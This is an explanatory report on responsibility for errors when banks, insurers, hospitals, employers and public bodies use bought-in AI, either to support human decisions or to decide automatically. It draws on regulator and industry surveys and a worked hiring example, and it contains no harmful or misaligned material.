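# Responsibility for errors when people decide with third-party AI and when AI decides alone

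## What is the difference between deciding with a vendor's AI and letting it decide?

Third-party AI is an AI system that an organisation buys or licenses from an outside supplier instead of building it. Banks, insurers, hospitals, employers and public bodies use such systems when they decide whom to interview, which claim to pay or which patient to see first. Some use the AI for decision support, meaning that a person sees its output and then makes the decision. Others use it to make automated decisions, where the output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. Both arrangements produce errors, and who is responsible for an error can depend on which one the organisation used.

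A decision that uses a vendor's AI involves up to four parties. The vendor, which EU law calls the provider, is the company that builds or supplies the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions. The reviewer, usually an employee of the deployer, sees the output before the decision takes effect. The affected person is the applicant, patient, customer or worker the decision is about. An automated decision has no reviewer, so only the vendor and the deployer can answer to the affected person.

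### Who built it and who decides

Who built an AI system is a separate question from who makes the decision, and US insurance regulators ask both. The *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) is a draft questionnaire from their national body, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), for a trial in ten states. For each high-risk model, insurers state whether they developed it internally or got it from a third party. On a separate line, they state whether it automates, augments or supports decisions.

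The answers can combine in four ways. Each cell below shows a kind of use found among 194 home insurers. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) summarises their survey responses for state regulators.

| | A person decides | The decision is automated |
|---|---|---|
| **Bought from a vendor** | Judging damage to a house from images | Choosing who sees an online advertisement |
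| **Built in-house** | Sorting incoming claims (triage) | Checking applications for home cover (underwriting) |

The fit is approximate, because Gaffney reports the origin of the models and their role in the decision separately. Insurers mostly bought their image models, for example, and over 60% of those models gave information to a person who made the decision. Underwriting is the loosest fit, because insurers built most of their underwriting models themselves but only about half of them were automated.

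An AI tool can also be partly bought and partly built. The NAIC's *Health Insurance AI/ML Survey Questions Documentation* (2024) lists four answers for insurers: internal development, development by a third party, internal development together with a third party, and internal development with third-party components. A screening tool that an employer's own programmers build on a licensed language model would fit the last category. If that tool rejects the wrong person, the fault may lie in the licensed model or in what the programmers added, and both companies may have to cooperate to find out which.

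Some deployers buy software from a vendor and also let the vendor make some of the decisions. The same questionnaire, for example, covers insurers that hire outside firms to manage the use of medical care, including approving treatment in advance, and it includes a question about which automated decisions those firms make.

### The steps from support to automation

The NAIC's three categories cover most of the range between a person deciding unaided and a system deciding alone. "Support" means the system provides information without suggesting a decision, "augmentation" means it suggests an answer to the person deciding, and "automation" means it works without human intervention. In hiring, a program that extracts each applicant's years of experience from a CV and displays them would be support. It would augment the recruiter's decision if it also put "reject" beside an applicant's name,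 and automate the decision if it sent the rejection on its own.

For one purpose, the NAIC treats models that augment decisions about consumers like models that automate them, counting both as having direct consumer impact. This grouping makes sense because a recommendation is already a complete decision that the reviewer need only accept. But the line between information and a recommendation is blurry. A score of 31 out of 100 is not an explicit recommendation, but a recruiter who sees it among scores in the 80s and 90s will probably read it as a recommendation to reject the candidate.

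The three categories have no separate name for a system that decides routine cases and passes on the rest, but British regulators call it "semi-autonomous". The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, used that term for some applications of AI within organisations. These systems can make a range of decisions on their own but are designed to bring in a person for critical or ambiguous ones. A likely example in health insurance is a system that decides non-fraudulent claims automatically, to speed them up, and refers suspicious claims onward. The NAIC asks insurers whether they use AI for either purpose.

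"Semi-autonomous" describes the system as a whole, but the AI decides whether each claim reaches a person. A reviewer can correct only the claims the AI flags as doubtful. When the AI is wrong and its output gives no sign of doubt, the claim goes through as routine and nobody sees it.

The regulators' latest survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), has a finer scale for AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps towards a goal. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), the scale runs from decision support, to acting within predefined rules, to conditional autonomy, where certain actions need human approval, to broad autonomy, where agents start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. Firms could report more than one level. Some 80% had agents giving decision support and 46%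 had agents acting within rules, so many must have had both. It therefore makes more sense to describe individual use cases as automated or not than whole companies.

AI agents also fit poorly into the older categories, which are based on the assumption that there is a decision to support. In remarks included in the NAIC's August 2026 meeting materials, Imsirovic contrasted agents with predictive AI, which scores or ranks things and usually supports a decision inside a well-defined process. An agent can update a record or move a case forward, so it may affect the process directly.

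### An invented example: 10,000 job applications

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications and licenses a screening tool from a vendor. Hiring is a realistic setting for third-party AI. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 65% of AI use cases in human resources used third-party systems, the highest share of any business area, compared with a third of use cases overall.

The tool recommends rejecting 8,000 applicants and advancing 2,000. Of the recommended rejections, 400 (one in twenty) are wrong because those applicants should have advanced under the employer's own criteria.

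In mode A (decision support), a recruiter reads each recommendation alongside the application and decides. In mode B (automated), the 8,000 rejections go out by email as soon as the tool produces them.

The tool makes the same 400 errors in both modes, but in mode A the recruiter could catch them. If the recruiter catches 100, the other 300 applicants still wrongly lose their chance of the job. If the recruiter catches none, the applicants fare the same as in mode B, but the employer's records show that a person decided every case. Catching none is a real possibility because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The recruiter can also add errors by overruling the tool when it was right.

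### Four senses of "responsible"

One of the 400 applicants was rejected after the tool marked them down for a three-year career break, which it treated as missing experience. Asking who is responsible for the rejection could mean any of four things.

Responsibility could mean having caused the error. The vendor's model produced the recommendation, the employer chose to use the model and, in mode A, the recruiter accepted the recommendation. The applicant might well have gone through if any of these steps had been different, so causation in this sense is widely shared and does little to settle who is responsible.

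Blame is narrower, because people deserve it only when they could and should have acted otherwise. A recruiter who had the CV open and plenty of time has a poor excuse for missing an error. If a manager allowed ten seconds per application, much of the blame belongs to the manager. When the AI decides alone, there is no recruiter to blame, and attention turns to whoever approved the tool, set it up or failed to test it.

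Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it, and either liability or blame can exist without the other. *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, 2022) sets out the standard rule in EU member states, which requires a claimant to prove that the other party was at fault, that damage occurred and that the fault caused the damage. A careless vendor whose tool harms nobody therefore owes nothing under that rule. Under strict liability, by contrast, the owner of an animal may have to pay for damage it does even if the owner was not careless. A contract can also change who finally bears the cost. If the vendor has given the employer an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses from a stated cause, the employer may compensate an applicant for harm from that cause and then recover the money from the vendor.

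Accountability is a duty to explain a decision and face consequences for it, whether or not money is owed. It can extend to correct decisions, since the 7,600 applicants whom the tool correctly screened out may also want to know why. Firms tend to divide this duty. In the 2024 survey, most firms using or planning to use AI named three or more people or bodies as accountable for it; 72% named executive leadership, 64% developers and data science teams, and 57% users in the business. This may make it harder for an applicant to know whom to complain to. An accountable firm also can't always explain its decisions. In the same survey, 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, which the Bank of England attributed mainly to third-party models.

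Moving from mode A to mode B changes all four answers because it changes who has control. Buiten and colleagues argue that autonomous systems shift control from owners and users to producers, and that this may justify shifting responsibility to producers too. The argument only partly applies to the screening tool. The vendor controls how the model scores a career break, but the employer can still choose the score below which people are rejected and whether someone reads the emails before they go out.

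### How mode A turns into mode B

The employer in the example may end up in mode B without ever choosing it. Reviewing 8,000 recommended rejections at three minutes per application takes a recruiter 400 hours, or ten working weeks. This puts the recruiter under pressure to read less, and ordinary software settings make that easy.

One such setting is a score cut-off. Suppose someone, perhaps the vendor's installer, set the recruiter's screen to hide applicants who score below 60 to keep the list manageable. This hides all 8,000. When the vacancy closes, the software sends a standard rejection to everyone the recruiter has not advanced. The recruiter has made a real decision on every application shown, but nobody has made one on the hidden applications, which include all 400 errors.

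A ranking can do the same without a cut-off. The tool sorts the 10,000 applicants from strongest to weakest, and the recruiter, who needs 50 people to interview, reads from the top and finds the fiftieth at place 600. The recruiter never reads the other 9,400, including 1,400 whom the tool had recommended advancing. No setting fixed the stopping point at 600, and with a different batch of applicants the recruiter might have stopped at 450 or 900.

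Recruiters left applications unread before they had AI, but when applications were sorted by arrival date, applicants ended up at the bottom by chance. If a vendor's AI ranks the applications and its model is flawed, the same kind of applicant ends up at the bottom every time, at every employer that uses the tool this way.

Insurance regulators define automated denial as denying an application "without human intervention on that particular application" (DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*). A denial counts as non-automated only if a person has both the ability and the responsibility to consider the AI's output and decide independently. The system must also be unable to deny the application by itself, and protocols must ensure that each recommendation is "actively reviewed and not adopted by default". Neither the hidden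 8,000 nor the unread 9,400 meet these conditions. Somebody may have chosen the cut-off of 60, but that person never considered the applicant with the career break. These definitions come from a 2023 survey of life insurers and do not bind employers. Data protection law has its own test, under which a decision counts as automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement.

The recruiter who selects all 8,000 names and clicks "confirm" is harder to classify. The NAIC's 2026 draft reserves "automation" for systems without human intervention, and a click is arguably an intervention. But its 2024 health questionnaire defines automated decision-making as involving "little to no" human involvement, and a single click for 8,000 people fits that definition fairly well.

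An employer in any of these positions could say in a survey, in good faith, that its tool only recommends and its recruiters decide, because it set up the process that way. But a log of which applications somebody opened would show that the tool, in effect, decided the rest.

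## How do banks and insurers divide decisions between people and bought-in AI?

Financial regulators in Britain and the United States have surveyed firms about who built their AI and how much it decides. Few firms report AI that works with no person involved, but many report AI that makes some decisions within limits. In Britain, outside suppliers provide a growing share of these systems, including about half of those that firms consider most important. These figures come from the firms' own descriptions of their systems.

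### The British survey of 2026

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published their fourth survey of AI in financial services on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT, 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies responded, and 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about AI agents. Some 86% of respondents were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators cautioned against comparing the years directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed.

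Reported AI adoption rates depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 government survey in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Across the economy, larger firms had adopted it at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, so a sample with many large banks will show much higher use than one with many small brokers and estate agents.

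Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. About 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

That 2% doesn't measure how many firms let AI make automated decisions, because an agent can act within predefined rules without anyone approving each case. If the employer in the hiring example used an agent to reject everyone who scored below 60, no person would decide those cases, but the agent would count as one acting within rules, a kind that 46% of firms had deployed. The question also covered only agents, which excluded older credit-scoring models that decline loans automatically.

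Most of the agents probably do internal work, since firms most often deployed them for office productivity and coding. About 16% of firms used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

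### Two different figures of 2%

The Bank of England reported that 2% of use cases in the 2024 survey, which 118 firms answered, had fully autonomous decision-making. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents, so the matching percentages don't show that nothing changed.

If 100 firms have 50 use cases each, and one at every firm is fully autonomous, then 2% of use cases are fully autonomous but 100% of firms have one. If only two of those firms have one each, the share is 2% of firms but 0.04% of use cases. We therefore can't tell from the surveys whether full autonomy became more or less common between 2024 and 2026.

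The Bank reported in 2024 that 55% of use cases had some degree of automated decision-making, "with 24% of those being semi-autonomous". "Those" refers to the 55%, so semi-autonomous systems made up about 13% of all use cases (0.24 × 0.55 = 0.132), rather than 24%. The Bank repeats "of those" in its summary, main text and description of the chart, so the phrase is probably not a mistake. The chart's subtitle refers to percentages of firms, but the text consistently refers to use cases.

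Semi-autonomous and fully autonomous systems together account for about 15% of use cases, which leaves about 40% with some other degree of automation. Many systems in that 40% may automate one step of a process and leave the final decision to a person, so the combined 55% is a poor estimate of how often AI decides alone.

### The growing share of bought-in systems

The British surveys show a clearer trend in who builds the AI. The table combines the Bank's 2024 results with the 2026 results reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (DIGIT and Wraight, 2026).

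| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all AI systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality share of all AI systems | – | 16% | 7% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

Materiality is a firm's own rating of how much a system matters. The 2024 definition included the money or number of customers involved, the system's importance to business decisions and its potential effect on the firm's finances. These factors mainly reflect importance to the firm, so a bank could rate a recruitment tool as low-materiality even though the tool largely determines whether an applicant gets an interview.

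In 2024, firms rated 16% of their third-party use cases as high-materiality, the same share as for all use cases. By 2026, third-party systems were more likely than others to be high-materiality (roughly 9.5% compared with 5.4%). These rates are calculated from third parties' share of all systems (about 39%), their share of high-materiality systems (53%), and the proportion of all systems that were high-materiality (7%).

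The 39% third-party share probably understates how much firms depend on outside suppliers. Generative AI accounted for 56% of all systems in 2026, so even if every third-party system was generative, at least 17% of all systems were generative but not counted as third-party. Few banks and insurers train large generative models from scratch, so many of these systems are probably the firm's own software running on another company's model. A firm may reasonably call such a system its own, but it can't fully explain errors that come from the model.

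### How firms check what they buy

Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their in-house systems, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems, according to Wraight. For the latter, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. Some firms must have reported both deep knowledge and reliance on vendors, since the two figures total more than 100%.

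A vendor's assurance can be accurate and still omit something important. The vendor of the screening tool could truthfully say that 95% of the tool's recommended rejections are correct. The employer still wouldn't know that the tool marks people down for career breaks unless it tested for that itself or heard about it from rejected applicants.

Some 54% of firms reported difficulty applying their own model risk rules to vendors' models, and 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems.

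In 2024, 84% of firms using AI had a person accountable for their overall AI framework. This accountability is separate from the personal duties that UK rules place on senior managers. If a bought-in system makes an error, the accountable person may have to explain it using little more than the vendor's documents.

British regulators can also oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury has designated four suppliers, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as critical to the financial system, and regulators were due to begin overseeing them in July 2026. Wraight notes that this oversight is limited to resilience and that regulated firms remain responsible for their own due diligence and risk management. The regime is therefore aimed much more at cloud outages that stop a bank from working than at vendors' models that wrongly reject people.

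### What US insurers report

In surveys by the NAIC, the national body of US insurance regulators, 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers, 58% of life insurers and 92% of health insurers were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). These figures can't be ranked fairly because the life and health surveys counted generalised linear models, a common statistical method, as AI, while the car and home surveys left them out.

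The health survey is more recent and more detailed. Sixteen states used their legal authority over insurers to conduct it, with answers due in January 2025. They required responses from companies that sold insurance in those states and had over $250 million in premiums nationally, and from others with a significant market share. The states agreed not to use the answers to judge a company's compliance with the law, which should have made candid answers less risky. The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* covers 93 companies, of which 78 were already using AI. Fifty-two companies had AI in production for strategic operations, such as contracting with doctors and hospitals, 42 for fraud detection and 31 for adjudicating claims.

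Eight of those 78 developed their AI entirely in-house. Another 43 developed it internally with third-party components, ten developed it together with a third party, and 12 got it from a third party. The other five gave no applicable answer. So 65 of the 78, or 83%, depended at least partly on an outside company. Humphreys gives the same breakdown in percentages but describes them as shares of models. The NAIC's table counts companies, so an insurer with 40 models counts the same as an insurer with one.

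Insurers also divided their algorithms between automation, augmentation and support (with generalised linear models left out). Of the 84 companies in the table, 54 put automation at 0%, and another 27 put it at 5% or less. One company answered 20% and two answered 75%. Averaging all 84 answers gives the following split:

| Role of the AI | Average share of a company's algorithms |
|---|---|
| Automation: no person intervenes | 3% |
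| Augmentation: the model suggests an answer | 31% |
| Support: the model only gives information | 45% |
| Other | 21% |

The "other" answers came largely from companies that put all or nearly all of their algorithms in that category, and several explained that they did not use AI for decisions or were still exploring it. The average also gives small and large companies equal weight. Many answers look like round guesses, since 21 companies put automation at exactly 5%. Some answers may not be independent, because several written answers in the survey are identical, which suggests that sister companies submitted the same text.

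Like British firms, these insurers rely heavily on questionnaires and contracts to check their vendors. Some go further, including one that requires vendors to take part in its AI review board. The board has a subgroup without product developers to avoid intellectual property problems. Because an insurer can be using third-party AI without knowing it, the same insurer periodically surveys its vendors to find any that have added AI since it hired them or whose AI it missed at the time.

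### Why insurers automate approvals more than denials

Health insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they pay for a treatment only if they approve it in advance. Far more of them report using AI to approve these requests than to deny them. The table shows the answers of the 76 companies that sell individual plans, for these and some other uses.

| Use of AI | Using, planning or exploring | In production |
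|---|---|---|
| Reviewing prior authorisations for approval | 52 | 29 |
| Reviewing prior authorisations for denial | 9 | 4 |
| Deciding non-fraudulent claims automatically | 29 | 18 |
| Detecting possible fraud and referring the claim | 38 | 22 |
| Hiring vendors that use AI to manage care | 34 | 28 |

The widely quoted comparison of 52 companies with nine includes AI that companies are still planning or beginning to research. Counting only AI in production, the figures are 29 and four. The gap is similar for other kinds of plan. Humphreys gives 47 against seven for small employers, 45 against five for larger employers and 14 against two for students, but these figures also include AI that is only planned or being explored.

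Even the production figures are approximate. In a separate question covering all types of plan, only 18 companies said they had AI in production for prior authorisation. Yet 29 reported using it for approvals in individual plans alone, so some companies must have understood the questions differently. "Reviewing for approval" could also include a tool that finds relevant passages in a medical record for a clinician, who then decides.

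The companies' written answers suggest that the gap is mainly a matter of policy. One insurer said its model was meant to approve a request automatically or send it for normal human review, "and NOT to deny authorizations". Others let vendors automate approvals but not denials. One of these also bars doctors and hospitals from using AI for anything that leads to a denial, delay or reduction of care unless a qualified clinician reviews it.

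There is good reason to automate approvals but not denials. If AI wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer loses money but the patient still gets care, whereas a patient who is wrongly denied has to appeal and may go without treatment. Limiting automation to approvals therefore leaves the insurer with most of the losses from the AI's unreviewed errors.

This policy also takes little staff time when most requests deserve approval, because the AI approves them and people review only the rest. It would take more in hiring, where most applicants don't get the job. If the employer in the example copied the insurers, the tool would advance 2,000 applicants automatically and a recruiter would have to read the other 8,000. At three minutes each, that would take the same 400 hours that made automation tempting.

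The policy also doesn't keep AI out of denials entirely. Suppose the AI approves 7,000 of 10,000 requests and a clinician denies 600 of the remaining 3,000. A person made every denial, but the clinician saw those requests only because the AI had not approved them, and may take that as a hint that something is wrong. At least one insurer is alert to this risk and described tools that monitor how long decisions take, to detect automation bias in the people who rely on AI.

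### Few use cases can make most of the decisions

Surveys can count firms, use cases or decisions, and the results can be very different. In the prior authorisation example, AI made 70% of the decisions, but a survey of use cases would count this as one use case.

Suppose the employer has 50 AI use cases. One is the screening tool in mode B, which rejects 8,000 applicants automatically and passes 2,000 to a recruiter. During the same hiring round, each of the other 49 helps a person make 40 decisions, or 1,960 in total. The results are:

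- Automated share of use cases: 1 ÷ 50 = 2%
- Automated share of decisions: 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 2,000 + 1,960) = 67%

More generally, if automated use cases are a share *s* of the total, they make most of the decisions when each handles more than (1 − *s*) ÷ *s* times as many as the average non-automated one. That threshold is 49 times for 2% of use cases, and roughly 29 times for the health insurers' average of about 3% of algorithms. Gaps that large are plausible. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each application gets through 800 in a 40-hour week, and software can handle far more. Firms also have most to gain from automating their highest-volume tasks.

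None of these surveys reports how many decisions AI makes, and some respondents noticed the problem. When the NAIC asked for the percentages of automation and support, one company objected that the question was "very poorly worded" and asked whether to answer "by count of decisions or by impact of decisions". The two answers can differ a lot, since an insurer might automate thousands of small claims but leave a few dozen life-changing treatment decisions to clinicians.

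Counting use cases also gives more weight to the firms that use AI most. In the 2026 British survey, almost half of firms reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of the total. If the third-party share rose by ten percentage points at those ten firms, the overall share would rise by about four points even if nothing changed at the other 186. Counting firms instead gives a small broker with one chatbot as much weight as a global bank with hundreds of systems.

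### How much AI is both bought-in and automated?

The published results of these surveys don't show how many AI systems are both third-party and automated. In the 2024 British survey, a third of use cases were third-party and 55% had some automated decision-making, so anywhere from none to all of the third-party use cases could have had it. The figures reported for 2026 can't be combined in this way, because those on autonomy count firms while those on third-party AI count systems.

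The closest evidence comes from written answers in the health survey. The NAIC asked insurers which automated decisions were made by the outside vendors they hired, or were considering hiring, to manage the use of care. Most of the answers that named a decision described automatic approval of prior authorisations. One vendor, Cohere, compares a patient's details with past requests that clinicians reviewed, estimates the probability that the treatment is medically necessary and approves the treatment if that probability is high enough. Other vendors reprice claims or review them afterwards.

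These answers confirm that vendors make automated decisions for insurers, but not how many. If Cohere's system approves the wrong request, the vendor estimated the probability and the insurer chose to rely on that estimate, possibly without any of its employees seeing the case. Regulators may soon have better data, because the NAIC's 2026 draft questionnaire records the origin and role of each high-risk model. Combining the two would show how often insurers buy AI that decides alone, though only for models they classify as high-risk.

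## What do surveys show about hospitals, employers and governments?

Hospitals and governments also get much of their AI from outside suppliers, and they mostly describe it as helping staff rather than replacing them. There is less evidence on whether they test what they buy, and very little on how closely anyone reviews the AI's output. Employers widely use software to manage workers, but the best international figures don't separate software that advises managers from software that decides.

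### Hospitals and the makers of their records systems

The American Hospital Association, a trade body, asks US hospitals about AI in its technology survey. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025). They found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate risks such as a patient getting worse or missing an appointment. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from the company that supplies their electronic health record system.

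By 2025, generative AI, which mostly writes text, had overtaken predictive AI in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of 2,203 hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The table shows who made each kind of AI, as a share of the hospitals using it.

| Maker of the AI, 2025 | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
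|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the records system | 74% | 61% |
| Another outside company | 68% | 85% |
| The hospital itself | 55% | 29% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because many hospitals use several sources. Only the second row is labeled "third-party" in the survey, but a records company is also an outside supplier, so the first two rows count as third-party AI here. Some of the third row may too, since Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means that hospitals modified commercial models, for example by writing their own prompts.

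The records company also influences whether a hospital uses AI. Hospitals with records from Epic, the market leader, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use either kind of AI than hospitals with other suppliers, after the researchers accounted for size, ownership and other differences. A hospital's choice of AI may therefore depend partly on a records system it chose years ago for other reasons.

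The survey lists what hospitals use AI for, but readers have to infer who makes the decisions. About 70% used it to predict how inpatients would fare and 41% to recommend treatments, and in both cases a clinician presumably decides what to do. But 32% had chatbots for patients, and staff probably don't read each reply before it is sent. The most common use, at 73%, was writing notes from recordings of appointments. Writing a note isn't a decision, but an error in it can lead a doctor who doesn't know that AI wrote it to make a wrong decision months later.

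### How many hospitals test their models

Local evaluation means testing a model on the hospital's own patients. A model that worked well where its maker developed it may do worse in a hospital whose patients are older or have different illnesses.

Nong and colleagues found that 61% of the hospitals using predictive models had evaluated them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) also used the 2023 survey in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They found that 44% of hospitals had evaluated all or most of their models for bias, and another 29% had evaluated some or a few. Nong's figures therefore seem to leave out hospitals that tested only some of their models. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported that fewer than half of hospitals were checking for bias, which probably understates how many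 do some testing.

Chang and colleagues also give the answers for 2024:

| Share of hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated all or most models | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Evaluated some or a few | 11% | 17% | 20% |
| Don't know | 15% | 21% | 18% |
| Remainder (presumably none) | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The share of hospitals that evaluated all or most models for bias rose by 13 percentage points in a year, but the share that evaluated any rose by only one point. It seems that hospitals already testing some models tested more of them, while few other hospitals started testing.

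Hardly any hospitals said they did no testing, but up to a fifth didn't know whether they had. The respondent is usually the chief information officer, who should know more than most. In some hospitals a clinical department may have tested the model without telling the IT staff, and in others perhaps nobody tested it. Confusion is likely because 74% of hospitals made more than one group accountable for evaluation, most often a special committee (66%) or department heads (60%).

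A hospital could answer "yes" whether it checked a model only before launch, by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of a few hundred patients, or repeats that comparison every month.

Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test models locally, probably because a hospital with the staff to build a model also has the staff to test one. Wealthier hospitals and members of hospital groups were also more likely to test locally. The survey's questions on testing concerned predictive AI, so these figures don't cover the generative tools that are now more common.

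### Employers use software to manage staff

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed employers about algorithmic management, meaning software that automates or supports managers' tasks (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025, *Algorithmic management in the workplace*). In 2024, interviewers telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers in six countries, at firms with at least 20 workers, and asked about 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers.

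In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. According to the OECD, 76% of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had between three and five.

The definition behind these adoption rates covers both automation and support, so the rates don't measure automated decision-making alone. A program that drafts a rota for a manager to change counts the same as one that assigns shifts by itself. The rates also combine tools that firms bought with tools they built.

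About 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions, but 64% had at least one concern about them. The most common was unclear accountability (28%), followed by tools whose logic is hard to follow and poor protection of workers' health (27% each). A manager could reasonably report both better decisions and unclear accountability, because software may improve rotas on average and the manager may still not know who should answer for a particular mistake. Suppose software gives a warehouse worker fewer shifts because a broken scanner made the worker seem slow. The manager approved the rota, someone else set the productivity target and a vendor wrote the software.

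The 28% figure comes from managers, not the workers they manage. Managers may not hear about every mistake, and when they do hear about one, they may have reason to think somebody else is accountable.

The survey is also about people who already have jobs, so it is only indirect evidence on hiring. The closest figure on suppliers for the screening tool in the example still comes from British finance, where outside companies supplied about two-thirds of AI use cases in human resources.

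### What US agencies disclose about their suppliers

US federal agencies publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases. In the 2025 inventory, the Department of Health and Human Services had the most active use cases, 447, up from 271 a year earlier (Government Executive, 2026). Across the government, agencies classed 445 use cases as "high-impact". *Memo 25-21*, from the White House budget office, requires agencies to follow minimum risk management practices for AI that could have significant effects. This requirement does not show how many agencies test the AI they buy.

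Only 115 of the 445 high-impact entries in AI Analytics' *Federal AI inventory* name a vendor. Agencies described 75 of those 115 systems as purchased, 35 as a mix of contracted and in-house work, and one as in-house. They gave no answer for the other four. So at least 110 of the 445, or 25%, involved an outside supplier. The true share could be much higher, because a blank vendor field doesn't mean the agency built the system itself.

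Law enforcement accounts for 74 of the 115 entries that name a vendor. The vendor field is blank for the other 330 systems, so someone wrongly flagged by one of them couldn't learn from that field whether a company had supplied it.

*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes how some agencies awarded new contracts because they wanted AI, while companies introduced it to others. When a company introduces the AI, an agency may have the tool before deciding who will test it or check its output.

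### New South Wales: bought software and few outside checks

An older Australian study has more detail on the role of staff. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) examined which systems state agencies and local councils in New South Wales were using or planning in 2023. The state's Ombudsman, which oversees public bodies, funded the research. The study defined "automated decision-making" broadly to include software that only guides or advises an official, whether or not it used AI.

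In 26 follow-up surveys, full automation was rare. In most cases, officials said that a person either had to act before a decision took effect or could still intervene. For example, Transport for NSW uses cameras to detect possible driving offences, but officers review the evidence before issuing a penalty.

In local councils, by contrast, the most common type of system was fully automated software that applies fixed rules, according to the longer report by ADM+S, the researchers' centre. Councils mostly used automation for simple, repetitive tasks, and several let people apply automatically for things such as parking permits or rubbish collection.

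Simple rules can still produce errors that a person would notice. The state registered some births automatically if the parents' details matched hospital records. The law bans offensive names, but a journalist registered a baby as "Methamphetamine Rules". The system had run its checks as designed, and no official read the name.

Commercial off-the-shelf software was common, and the state's framework for assessing AI projects did not apply to it at the time, so public bodies could avoid the assessment by buying a finished product. In the follow-up surveys, testing for accuracy was common both before and after launch, but risk assessments and legal advice were less common. According to Cyber Daily, the Ombudsman's office said it did not know how agencies had designed, tested or monitored each system.

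Weatherall and colleagues also describe a problem they call "flick the switch", in which a supplier adds AI to software that an agency already has. This could easily happen to the employer in the hiring example. Suppose it tests its recruitment software in January, when it only stores applications, and an update in June turns on AI ranking by default. The employer can truthfully say that it tested the product, but it never tested the ranking, which is the part that affects applicants.

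### Delegating a task is not the same as automating a decision

AI suppliers can also get evidence by studying how customers use their products. Anthropic, which makes Claude, classifies samples of use as "automation" or "augmentation". Automation means the user gives Claude a task and adds little or nothing, while augmentation means the user learns from Claude, gets feedback or works through a task with it. US insurance regulators use "augmentation" in a different sense.

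*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 45% of conversations in the Claude app in November 2025 were automation and 52% were augmentation. Automation had risen from 41% in January 2025 to about 49% that August before falling. Automation was more common among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, at 77% of use in Anthropic's September 2025 report. That share had fallen sharply by February 2026, according to *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), although PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

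The newest edition, from June 2026, measures how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programming, than in the company's chat and office products. When writing blog posts, people typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude in the chat and office products, but typically gave it a single instruction in Claude Code.

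None of these figures measures how often AI makes automated decisions about people. Many of the tasks don't involve a decision about anyone, and the most common one in November 2025 was fixing errors in software. Even when a task concerns a person, the output usually goes back to the user. If a recruiter pastes in a CV and asks whether to reject the applicant, Anthropic would probably count the exchange as automation, but the recruiter still decides. Anthropic also counts it as automation when a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual.

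The reverse can also happen. A recruiter might spend an hour working out selection rules with Claude, questioning and revising each one, which would be augmentation. If the employer's software then applied the rules to 10,000 applications and emailed 8,000 rejections, that conversation would have led to automated decisions.

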